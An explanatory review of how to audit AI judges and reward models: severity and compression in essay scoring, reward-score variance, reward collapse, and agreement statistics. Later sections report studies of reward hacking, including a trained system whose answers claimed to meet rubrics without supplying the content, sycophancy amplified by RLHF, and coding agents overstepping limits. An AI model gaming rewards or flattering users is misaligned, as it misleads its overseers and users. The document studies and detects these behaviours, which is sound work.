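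### Twelve judges, 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* applied the classical rater measurements to AI judges. It used 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam that awards up to 200 points for each of five skills, and 1,400 English essays from four sets in a public collection called ASAP. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored the essays three times each. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through, leaving 11 judges for the English essays. The author pre-registered his hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data.

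On the Brazilian essays, the average score from Llama 3.3 70B was 30 points above the human average, and the average from Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points below it. The other ten judges fell in between, all below the humans. The judges' averages therefore spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Yet their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation doesn't change when a judge subtracts the same amount from every score. A developer who chose among these judges by correlation wouldn't learn that one of them fails many students whom another passes.

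Trained human raters also differ in severity, but much less than AI judges do. Two trained people scored each English essay, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the most lenient and most severe AI judge was 15–33%. A gap between the extremes of 11 judges is naturally larger than a gap between two people, so the audit also compared the standard deviations of severity. The AI judges' standard deviation was 8 to 15 times the trained raters'.

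The study is a single-author preprint, and its models date from 2024 to early 2026. It limited each reply to 100 tokens (word fragments), so the judges had to give scores without first reasoning in writing, which might have changed the results. The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from websites that correct practice essays, with one set of scores per essay and no record of who gave them. Severity was measured against these scores, so a claim that a judge is too severe depends on their accuracy. The 219-point range doesn't, because the judges all scored the same essays.

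Repeating the scoring did little for accuracy. The audit measures self-consistency with

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rep}}/k}$$

where σ²_essay is the variance between essays, σ²_rep is the variance between repeated scorings of one essay, and *k* is the number of scorings that the developer averages. Nine judges reached 0.8 with a single scoring and the other three with two. But on three of the four English sets, even the best judge was further from a human rater than the second human rater was. Averaging removes the random part of a judge's error and leaves its severity and its mistaken preferences in place.

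### What human-scored essays can repair

If a judge is simply too severe, a developer can have people score a sample of essays and add the average difference to all the judge's scores. The audit tested this correction on essays outside the sample. Before any correction, the judges' typical error (the root-mean-square difference from the human score) was 191 points. It fell to 167 with a sample of 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line to the sample, which can also widen the spread of a judge's scores, reduced the error to 154.

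So ten essays were enough to get most of the improvement this method can give, but a large error remained. The correction removes a judge's offset but leaves its disagreement with people about which essays are better. Some of that disagreement must come from errors in the human scores.

The effect is easiest to see with a pass mark of 600. Of all essays, 56% had a passing human score but a failing score from Amazon's Nova Lite. A correction based on 100 essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed despite a failing human score, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

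A correction may also stop working when the task changes. When the judges in the audit gave one overall score instead of five separate ones, with the same essays and language, their severity shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores.

### Compression, noise and the ends of the scale

Adding a constant is enough only if a judge is equally severe towards weak and strong work. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Some of this apparently severe compression is regression to the mean, which would make even a perfect judge look compressed. Human scores are partly luck, so the lowest-scoring essays include some that were unlucky, and a second scorer will tend to place those higher. The top group likewise includes lucky essays that a second scorer will tend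 to place lower.

The English essays allowed a fairer test, because the audit could sort them by one human's scores and compare the judges with the other human. Compression remained on two of the four sets, where all 11 judges became more severe as the essays got better. The median slope was −0.72 points on a scale five points wide for one set and −3.28 on a scale twelve points wide for the other. A third set showed no compression. On the fourth, which consists of long narratives, the judges put weak and strong essays further apart than the human did. Compression therefore varies with the essays being graded, so a developer can't remove it with a single correction to each judge.

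Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, provide a way to see how much noise alone can flatten a judge's scores. One of their tests used 258 essays by learners of English, which two people had rated from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar. The judges were three newer, low-priced language models and two set-ups of Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. For each judge, they fitted a straight line that predicts its score from the human label, the rounded average of the two ratings. The slopes ran from 0.29 to 0.44, where a slope of 1 would mean that the judge's scores rise by a full level whenever the label does.

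Even fitting the same kind of line to one human's ratings against the other's gives a slope of only 0.50. The two people use the scale in much the same way, but their disagreements about individual essays flatten the line. Much of the flatness of the judges' line could therefore be ordinary noise.

Rating noise probably doesn't explain all of the judges' low slope, though. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the comparison favours the judges, because an average of two ratings is less noisy than a single one. If the two raters' errors are independent and equally large, half of the variance in each rating is real and half is error. Averaging halves the error variance, so a third rater of the same kind would have a slope of about 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67 against the average, well above the judges' slope.

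The histograms of the same judges show a downward shift in scores that the slopes don't reveal. Humans gave a 4 or 5 in about 25% of individual ratings, while none of the five judges gave those levels to more than 4.2% of its items. The judges weren't simply avoiding the ends of the scale, because they also gave 1s more often than the humans did. Humans gave a 1 in only 11 of 3,096 ratings, while each judge gave between 30 and 376 in about 1,550. Moving all of one Jev set-up's scores up a level raised its exact agreement with the labels from 13% to 50%.

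In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), AI judges' scores did gather in the middle. Doctors screen for dementia by asking patients to draw a clock, and they score the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). The AI judges scored 597 drawings, with about 100 at each level, so a lack of variety in the drawings can't explain the narrow spread of scores. GPT-5 scored 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0 as 1s, and 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5 as 4s. The other judges showed the same pattern, and it was stronger in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

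A common summary statistic, the share of scores within one point of the correct score, hid this because it counts one-point errors towards the middle as successes. GPT-5 was within one point 92% of the time, about as often as an image model that the researchers had trained on thousands of scored drawings (91%).

Here too, some errors towards the middle are unavoidable, because a grader that misjudges a drawing worth 0 can only score it too high. The same limits applied to the trained image model, and 25.6% of its scores were wrong towards the middle, compared with 34.0% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's excess over the trained model was therefore 8.4 percentage points, much less than the full 34.0%.

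GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5, which suggests that it can't tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues cite the 26 as evidence that it can recognise top-quality drawings but tends not to give them the top score. If that were so, most of its 5s should have gone to the drawings that deserved them.

### High scores and ties

The essay judges were mostly severe, but judges of chatbot answers often look generous. Girrbach and colleagues used pairs of answers in which one was preferred to the other. On a ten-point scale, the judges usually gave the preferred answer a high score, often above 8, and some gave the rejected one between 7 and 8 on average. A high average could mean that both answers were good. Ties are harder to justify, since one answer in each pair is labeled as better.

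The study reports how often each judge scored the preferred answer higher than the other, and how often it scored the preferred answer at least as high. The difference is the share of ties, which the table shows for two of the judges.

| Judge and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Rejected answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1–5 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1–10 | 61% | 27% | 12% |
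| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 17% | 69% | 14% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34% | 34% | 32% |

A wider scale broke many of the ties. For Llama, the share of pairs in the right order, meaning the order preferred by GPT-4 (itself an AI judge), rose by 11 points and the share in the wrong order by 4, so the extra scores carried some information. For InternLM, both shares rose by about 17 points, as they would if it had broken its ties at random. Its histogram improved without any improvement in its judgement. A wider spread of scores also doesn't necessarily bring a judge closer to other graders.

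How generous a judge looks also depends on the rubric. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, compared five AI judges with native speakers who graded answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. On average, four of the judges scored answers 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than the native speakers did, and GPT-5.4 scored them 1.1 points lower. Only one person graded each answer, so differences of this size might be partly due to human error. The rubrics consisted largely of penalties for specific errors, so a judge that overlooked an error gave a higher score. If a rubric gave points for specific merits instead, the same careless reading would make the judge look severe.

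### Does a narrow spread mean a lazy judge?

Giving everything the same safe score takes almost no effort, yet it can match human labels surprisingly often. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests used chatbot answers that people had rated for qualities such as correctness. A rule that ignored the answers and always predicted the same level for a given quality matched the human label 60% of the time. Six of the seven judge set-ups in the main test did worse, even though they received the answers.

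But a narrow spread has several innocent explanations, and each one calls for a different test.

The answers in the batch may really be similar in quality. The balanced set of clock drawings ruled this out, and a developer without such a set can add copies of answers with serious mistakes inserted.

The rubric may be too vague for the judge to know what a 5 looks like. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5 thirty scored drawings, five for each level, the share of top-quality drawings that received a 5 rose from 22% to 52%. At the bottom of the scale, correct scores rose only from 35% to 41%. The lack of examples, which the judge couldn't have made up for by working harder, therefore explains a good part of the problem at the top of the scale but little of it at the bottom.

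Parts of the scale may also be meant for work that the batch doesn't contain. The human raters of the learners' essays almost never gave a 1, so a judge that never gave one would have been following their practice. The top level is less clear, because its label for grammar described the writing as native-like. A judge that took this label literally would rarely give the top score to a learner, while people who had read many learners' essays might give it to the best ones. Rao and Callison-Burch list such unwritten conventions among several possible causes of the low scores and say that their data can't separate these causes.

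Caution is the hardest explanation to rule out, because it can be the right policy. Let the true quality of the answers have mean μ and variance σ²_q, and let the judge's impression *x* of an answer be its true quality plus an error with variance σ²_e. If both are normally distributed, the score with the smallest expected squared error is

$$\mu + \rho\,(x - \mu), \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2_q}{\sigma^2_q + \sigma^2_e}$$

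When the two variances are equal, ρ is 0.5. The judge should then move each impression halfway back to the average, and its scores will have only 71% of the true standard deviation. As the errors grow, ρ approaches 0. A conscientious judge that can't tell the answers apart should give them all the average score, as a lazy judge might.

A developer can use gold items to tell sensible caution from needless compression by regressing the true scores on the judge's scores, the reverse of the usual comparison. The slope is 1 for a judge that follows this formula, because a one-point difference in its scores corresponds on average to a one-point difference in quality. If the slope is greater than 1, the judge's information justified spreading its scores further. If it is near 0, the scores carry no information.

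AI judges allow another test, because they calculate a probability for every possible score before printing one. Girrbach and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. Suppose a judge prints an 8 for two answers, but its probabilities were 60% for 8 and 40% for 9 on the first answer, and 60% for 8 and 40% for 7 on the second. The weighted scores are 8.4 and 7.6, which breaks the tie. Across several benchmarks, these weighted scores and a related method ordered pairs of answers at least as well as the printed scores, with average gains of up to five percentage points. Some of these judges' ties therefore came from rounding, which hid a difference in the probabilities.

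If a judge scores poorly to save effort, making it work harder should help. Rao and Callison-Burch reran their three language models at high reasoning effort, and all three still gave lower scores than the human raters on six of the seven sets of graded items. This counts against laziness as the cause of their severity. It is weaker evidence about compression, because the study doesn't report slopes at high effort.

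A narrow spread is therefore weak evidence of laziness, but it is a reason to run these tests. A wide spread is also weak evidence of care, since the coin-tosser produces one too.

### When a judge's scores suddenly change

A judge's histogram is more informative when the developer can compare it with an earlier one for the same items. Developers who use hosted AI judges need this comparison because the provider can replace or withdraw the underlying model. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared pairs of models in which a developer might treat one as an upgrade of the other, using the same Brazilian essays and rubric.

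| Old and new judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. If a school had tracked its students' writing with Sonnet and upgraded from 4.5 to 4.6, scores would have dropped by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, even if the writing had not changed. Scoring 100 essays by hand for each version would, on average, have removed almost all of this false decline.

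A single histogram can't show whether its shape comes from the judge, the essays or the rubric. If the shape changes while the essays and rubric stay the same, the judge or the software that runs it must have changed.

The comparison doesn't show whether the change was for the better. Sonnet's average moved from 56 points below the human scores to 189 below, while Nova's moved from 148 below to 23 below. Without the human scores, both would look like large jumps. Agreement with the human scores also changed in four of the five cases, improving in two and worsening in two, although the author had predicted that upgrades would shift severity but not agreement.

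Monitoring for such changes takes little work. The developer has each new version score the same set of essays and averages the per-essay differences in score. These differences had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so an average over 20 essays has a standard error of 11 to 23 points. That is enough to detect a shift of 133 points easily, but not one of 19. In the audit's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, and the smallest change required about 100 essays.

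People may remember essays they have scored before, so for human graders it is often better to compare colleagues who score new, randomly assigned items. If the entropy of only one grader's scores falls sharply after lunch, the cause could be fatigue, a new shortcut or a misunderstood instruction, and the timing may help to identify which. Neither kind of monitoring detects a grader that has been lazy from the start, because there is no earlier, better pattern to compare its scores with.

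## What the spread of a reward model's scores means

An AI judge's rubric describes what an answer that scores 8 out of 10 should look like, but a reward model's scores have no such description. Developers usually train reward models on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, which show which answer someone preferred but not what score either one deserves. Much of what a histogram of reward scores shows may therefore be an arbitrary result of training.

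### From choices to scores

The usual method is to fit the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula for the outcomes of paired comparisons. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model gives each answer *i* a positive strength *p*ᵢ and sets the chance that a judge prefers *i* to *j* at *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). If we write each strength as *e*^*r*, where the score *r* can be any number, this becomes

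$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%.

To train a reward model, a developer takes a language model, adds a final layer that outputs a single number, and has it score both answers in each pair. Training then adjusts the model to make people's choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice people made. If people chose answer A and the model scores it one point above B, the penalty is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If it scores A one point below B, the penalty is 1.31.

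The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes neither the prediction nor the penalty. Because people compare answers to the same prompt, the penalty doesn't depend on how the scores for one prompt compare with the scores for another. If a reward model scores three answers to a question about cooking and three to a question about tax, a second model that gives the same scores plus 10 for every answer about tax will receive the same penalty.

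| | Cooking answers | Tax answers | Mean of all six | Variance of all six | Chance that the best tax answer beats the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 88% |
| Second reward model | 0, 1, 2 | 10, 11, 12 | 6 | 25.67 | 88% |

The two reward models give the same preferences and fit the training data equally well, but the second histogram has two separate clusters. Somebody who looked only at that histogram might conclude that the tax answers were far better. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proves that, in general, adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every comparison within that prompt unchanged, while the share of the variance that lies between prompts can take almost any value.

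### Variance between prompts and within them

The variance of a reward model's scores has two parts, as the variance of repeated scores does. For the second reward model, the variance between the prompts' average scores is 25, and the variance among the scores of answers to the same prompt averages 0.67.

The split can sometimes separate the honest grader from the coin-tosser. If every prompt is either so easy that all its answers are good or so hard that all are bad, the honest grader's variance lies entirely between prompts, while nearly all of the coin-tosser's lies within them. But if seven in ten answers to every prompt are good, both graders' variance lies within prompts, and the split can't distinguish them. Scores that cluster by prompt also don't prove that a grader responds to quality, because a grader that favours certain topics would produce the same pattern.

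Real reward models' scores cluster strongly by prompt. On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that 34–64% of the variance in six reward models' scores came from differences between prompts, compared with about 0% for the human ratings. On the older HelpSteer set, the share was 45–65% for 18 reward models and AI judges, compared with 26% for the human ratings. Noise in the human ratings lowers that 26%, and correcting for it gives 32–42%.

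Some of these differences between prompts reflect how helpful the answers are. In one experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled four answers to each of 378 HelpSteer prompts and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest, as a developer might when choosing training data. People had rated the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. A random selection would average 2.83, while the selections based on six different reward models averaged 3.20 to 3.33. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt. This kept the answers to each prompt in the same order but lowered the average rating of the selected answers for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

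The three reward models trained on pairs lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, and the three trained on ratings lost 0.07 to 0.15. The losses for the models trained on pairs are surprisingly small, since training on pairs doesn't fix the constant added to each prompt's scores. The likely reason is that one network scores every prompt, so what it learns about good answers to one question carries over to others. A developer can't assume this has happened, though, and has to check comparisons between prompts against outside ratings.

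### Why training needs spread within a prompt

During reinforcement learning, the system being trained typically writes several answers to a prompt. A common kind of algorithm subtracts the average score for that prompt, then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. The subtraction removes any constant that the reward model adds for the prompt. For *G* answers with rewards *R*₁ to *R*_G and average R̄, the update is

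$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (R_i - \bar R)\,\nabla \log \pi_i$$

where ∇ log π*ᵢ* is the change to the system's weights that would make answer *i* more likely. If every answer earns the same reward, every bracket is zero and the system learns nothing. More generally, the size of *g* is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents and sorted the prompts into six equal groups by the variance of their rewards. The part of the training update that came from the task grew steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest. The update also included terms that keep the system varied and close to its starting point, and their contribution was the same size in every group. These terms therefore dominated on low-variance prompts, and they push the system in the same direction whatever the prompt is. Training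 only on the high-variance prompts improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low reward variance slows training even when the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. Let *V* be the variance of the rewards for answers the system is likely to write, averaged over prompts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to *V*^(−1/3), so cutting *V* to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

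Low variance in a reward model's scores makes the first training update small. Razin and colleagues show that it also makes the higher derivatives small, which keeps the updates from growing quickly once training begins. An accurate reward model can still have low variance, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. For example, a reward model that gives three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order, is perfectly accurate but barely separates them.

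Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs that Pythia had generated. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking but moved the scores closer together. The researchers first put all the reward models on the same scale, because multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance without changing anything important.

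| Reward model | Variance on Pythia's answers | Pairs of Pythia's answers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All training prompts used Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Half did | 0.555 | 64% |
| None did | 0.314 | 59% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on Pythia's answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the correlation for accuracy is negative partly because they include the squeezed model, which the researchers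 built to be accurate and slow.

A large variance doesn't make a reward model good, either. Razin and colleagues also compared four public reward models. The one with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard test of ranking accuracy, had the largest variance for every system they trained. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own reward, but not in the true reward. In the main experiment, the true reward also levelled off sooner with the less accurate reward models, and could fall if training went on long enough.

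The variance of the scores depends on both the reward model and the system being trained, because a reward model may separate one system's answers well and another's hardly at all. Low variance is a sign that training will be slow, but it doesn't show that the reward model ignored the answers, since the answers may be similar in quality.

### Reward collapse

Even a healthy spread of scores within each prompt can be an artefact of training. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023) describes how a reward model trained on rankings until it fits them almost perfectly can end up with the same distribution of scores for every prompt.

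Suppose people rank three answers to each prompt, and scores must lie between 0 and 1. Whatever the prompt, the Bradley–Terry penalty is smallest when the best answer gets 1, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0. The middle answer gets 0.5 because it should be as far as possible from both of the others. If the prompt asks for the capital of New Zealand and people rank Wellington above Auckland above Sydney, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, even though Auckland and Sydney are both wrong. Three stories of gradually decreasing quality would get the same scores. A ranking gives the order of the answers but not the distances between them, so the training formula determines the distances. The proposed remedy is to use different formulas for different kinds of prompts.

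The result applies to the end of long training, which a developer who stops after one pass through the data may never reach. It doesn't conflict with the strong clustering that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found, because two prompts can have distributions with the same shape but very different averages.

Their study does support the idea that rankings leave out information about prompts. They trained some reward models to also match the average human rating for each prompt, and compared them with otherwise identical models. On new prompts, people rated the answers selected by the larger of two model sizes 0.12 points higher with this extra training than without it. But the model without it was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, getting 76.1% correct against 75.3%.

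Later papers use similar names for different problems. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "reward collapse" for cases where a system is trained on preferences without a separate reward model and the reward implied by its behaviour drifts away from what people want. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe "preference collapse", in which the trained system almost ignores minority preferences. They trace this collapse to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it could occur even with a perfect reward model.

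### When scores rise during training

Developers watch the average reward during training, and it normally rises. If the reward model and the prompts stay the same, the arbitrary constants cancel, so the rise means that the system now writes answers that this reward model scores more highly. If the mix of prompts changes, the rise may not mean this. In the cooking and tax example, a batch with more tax questions would raise the second reward model's average without any change in the answers.

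A real rise in scores can come from better answers, answers that exploit a flaw in the reward model, flattery that the reward model has learned to favour, or a combination of these. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a standard algorithm. The model's helpfulness score rose from 44.8 to 79.2, while the rate at which it gave in to users on a sycophancy test rose from 34.1% to 67.6%. The researchers conclude that reward alone is not enough to detect exploitation, because good and exploitative answers can both score highly.

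In *OPD Before RL* (2026), for example, an AI judge supplied the reward for answers to science questions. Two versions of a system ended training with scores of 0.830 and 0.894. Many answers from the lower-scoring version claimed to meet the rubric without containing the required content. A search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers, against 1.7% for the other version. The same judge then regraded the flagged answers, with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone, and the scores fell to 0.404 and 0.889. The second score could fall only slightly because so few of that version's answers were regraded, and the search would have missed a trick that used other phrases. But the fall from 0.830 to 0.404 shows that more than half of an apparently good score came from unsupported claims.

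A second reward model can provide another check, because a trick that works on one may fail on the other. In *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that reward models that perform similarly on ordinary answers can score a trained system's answers very differently. Reward models are also more likely to disagree about answers selected for having the highest scores. If the reward used in training keeps rising while another reward model's scores stay flat, the developer has a reason to read the answers. This check would miss a flaw that both reward models share, because their scores would rise together.

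Some newer detectors use the reward model's internal representations instead of its scores. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compare the representation of each new answer with those of answers from before reinforcement learning. They flag an answer if fewer than 1% of the earlier answers would be expected to deviate as much, and they track the share of flagged answers during training. Across four language models and 15 datasets, exploitative answers were outliers and normal ones were not. GPT-4 labeled the exploitative answers, so the evidence depends partly on another AI judge. The method also requires access to the reward model's internals, which a score table doesn't provide.

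### Finding flattery in reward scores

Scores can reveal flattery if the developer chooses which answers to score. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models. They compared the two averages within each prompt, which cancelled the arbitrary constants. The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

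They also work out what this gap does in training. Let *p* be the share of the system's answers that agree with the mistake, Δ the average reward for agreeing minus the average for correcting, and β the strength of the training. When β is small,

$$\text{change in } p \approx \beta\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

If 20% of the answers agree with the mistake, Δ is 0.5 and β is 0.5, the share that agree rises to about 24%. If Δ is −0.5, the share falls to about 16%. A system that almost never agrees with the mistake hardly changes, because *p* is close to zero. Under stronger training, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can matter more than the averages.

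To test the prediction, Shapira and colleagues had a system write *N* answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As *N* grew, the kept answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. The gaps came from a different system's answers, which makes this a fair test.

A positive gap doesn't prove that the reward model is sycophantic in the sense used here, because the model may score the wrong answer higher when it can't identify the correct one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore counts only questions that the reward model gets right. The table shows how often five reward models switched from the correct answer to one that the user had suggested on those questions.

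| Reward model | School maths (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 87% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 60% | 35% | 34% | 55% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25% | 22% | 20% | 37% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 76% | 50% | 27% | 55% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 24% | 12% | 31% |

A single reward model's switching rate varies so much between subjects that a test on one subject is a poor guide to another. Some switching might be reasonable, because a user's suggestion is evidence when the reward model is unsure. This reason is weaker in school maths, where anyone can calculate the answer, yet four of the five reward models switched for at least half of the questions.

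The same study tried to remove the bias by deleting the part of each reward model's internal representation that separates agreement from disagreement. This reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate on BigBench from 37% to 16%, but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's rate on school maths from 76% to 89%.

Sycophancy is easier to find in a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named qualities. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted such a model to preferences from Gemma, a Google language model instructed to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, yet its fitted weight was positive. The developer could see this directly in the weights, but not in a histogram of the total scores. Penalising sycophancy made the reward less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

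## Agreement between graders and what it hides

When two graders score the same answers, a developer can compare their scores item by item. This exposes a grader that scores at random, because it matches an honest grader only as often as chance predicts. But graders can also agree because they make the same mistakes, and agreement alone doesn't rule this out.

### Agreement beyond chance

*Raw agreement* is the share of items to which two graders give the same score. Suppose two honest graders score a batch of 1,000 answers, of which 750 are good. Each passes 90% of good answers and fails 90% of bad ones. We also assume *conditional independence*, meaning that once we know whether an answer is good, knowing whether one grader misjudged it doesn't help us predict whether the other did. Both graders then pass 81% of the good answers (0.9 × 0.9) and 1% of the bad ones (0.1 × 0.1), or 610 answers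 in total on average. The table compares this pair with an honest grader and a coin-tosser who score the same batch.

| | Two honest graders | Honest grader and coin-tosser |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 610 | 490 |
| Only the first passes | 90 | 210 |
| Only the second passes | 90 | 210 |
| Both fail | 210 | 90 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 58% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 58% | 58% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0 |

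Every grader here passes 700 answers, and two graders who each pass 70% at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). *Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement *P*ₒ with this chance agreement *P*ₑ:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

For the honest pair, kappa is (0.82 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.57. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

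If the graders' errors are conditionally independent, a little algebra gives

$$P_o - P_e = 2p(1-p)\,J_1 J_2$$

where *p* is the share of good answers and *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the two graders' values of Youden's *J*. For the honest pair this is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.24. The coin-tosser's *J* is 0, so it agrees with every other grader at the chance level, whatever the batch.

A kappa of 0 doesn't show which of the two graders is the coin-tosser, but a third grader can help. If A and B have a kappa of 0.57 with each other and C has a kappa near 0 with both, C is the odd one out. With two coin-tossers and one honest grader, all three kappas would be near 0 and the developer couldn't tell who was honest. Fifty shared answers are enough to distinguish a kappa of 0.57 from luck, since a coin-tosser's kappa would rarely exceed 0.28 by chance. On 1,000 answers, it would rarely exceed 0.06.

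### Which measure to use

Kappa suits two graders who sort the same items into categories. For ordered scores, weighted kappa counts 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same item and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were shuffled among the items. It works with any number of graders and with missing scores, so it suits projects where each contractor grades only some of the items. For the honest pair, alpha is 1 − 0.18/0.42 = 0.57, the same as kappa. Researchers who classify texts often want an alpha of at least 0.8, which these two graders would miss even though each is 90% accurate.

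The *intraclass correlation* suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items. One common form is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{grader}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

where σ²_grader is the variance that comes from differences in severity. Suppose one grader gives five answers 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a stricter grader gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, although the graders never give an answer the same score. Here σ²_item is 2.5, σ²_grader is 2 and there is no random error, so the intraclass correlation is 2.5/4.5 = 0.56.

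Another form omits σ²_grader from the formula and would give 1. It is good enough for ranking answers when the same graders scored every one. If different graders score different answers, or if there is a pass mark, severity matters and the developer needs the first form. An ordinary correlation would hide differences in severity, as it did for the essay judges whose averages spanned 219 points.

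### When nearly every item deserves the same label

Kappa depends on the batch as well as on the graders. The table shows how kappa changes when the two honest graders, with the same error rates as before, score batches with more good answers.

| Share of good answers | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 82% | 58% | 0.57 |
| 95% | 82% | 76% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 82% | 81% | 0.07 |

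Kappa can be negative even when graders agree on almost everything. If two graders each flag one of 100 answers, but not the same one, they agree on 98% of the answers. They would agree on 98.02% by chance, so kappa is −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) ran into this problem when comparing AI judges with human reviewers on whether coding agents had overstepped their limits. Kappa for one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, ranged from 0.85 to −0.02, depending on the kind of violation. After reading the judges' reasoning, the researchers attributed most of the negative values to the rarity of some violations rather than to guessing.

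The effect can occur within a single project. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in court judgments, reports a weighted kappa of 0.91 for a count that varied widely between items. On rating scales where one score dominated, kappa indicated much weaker agreement than other statistics did.

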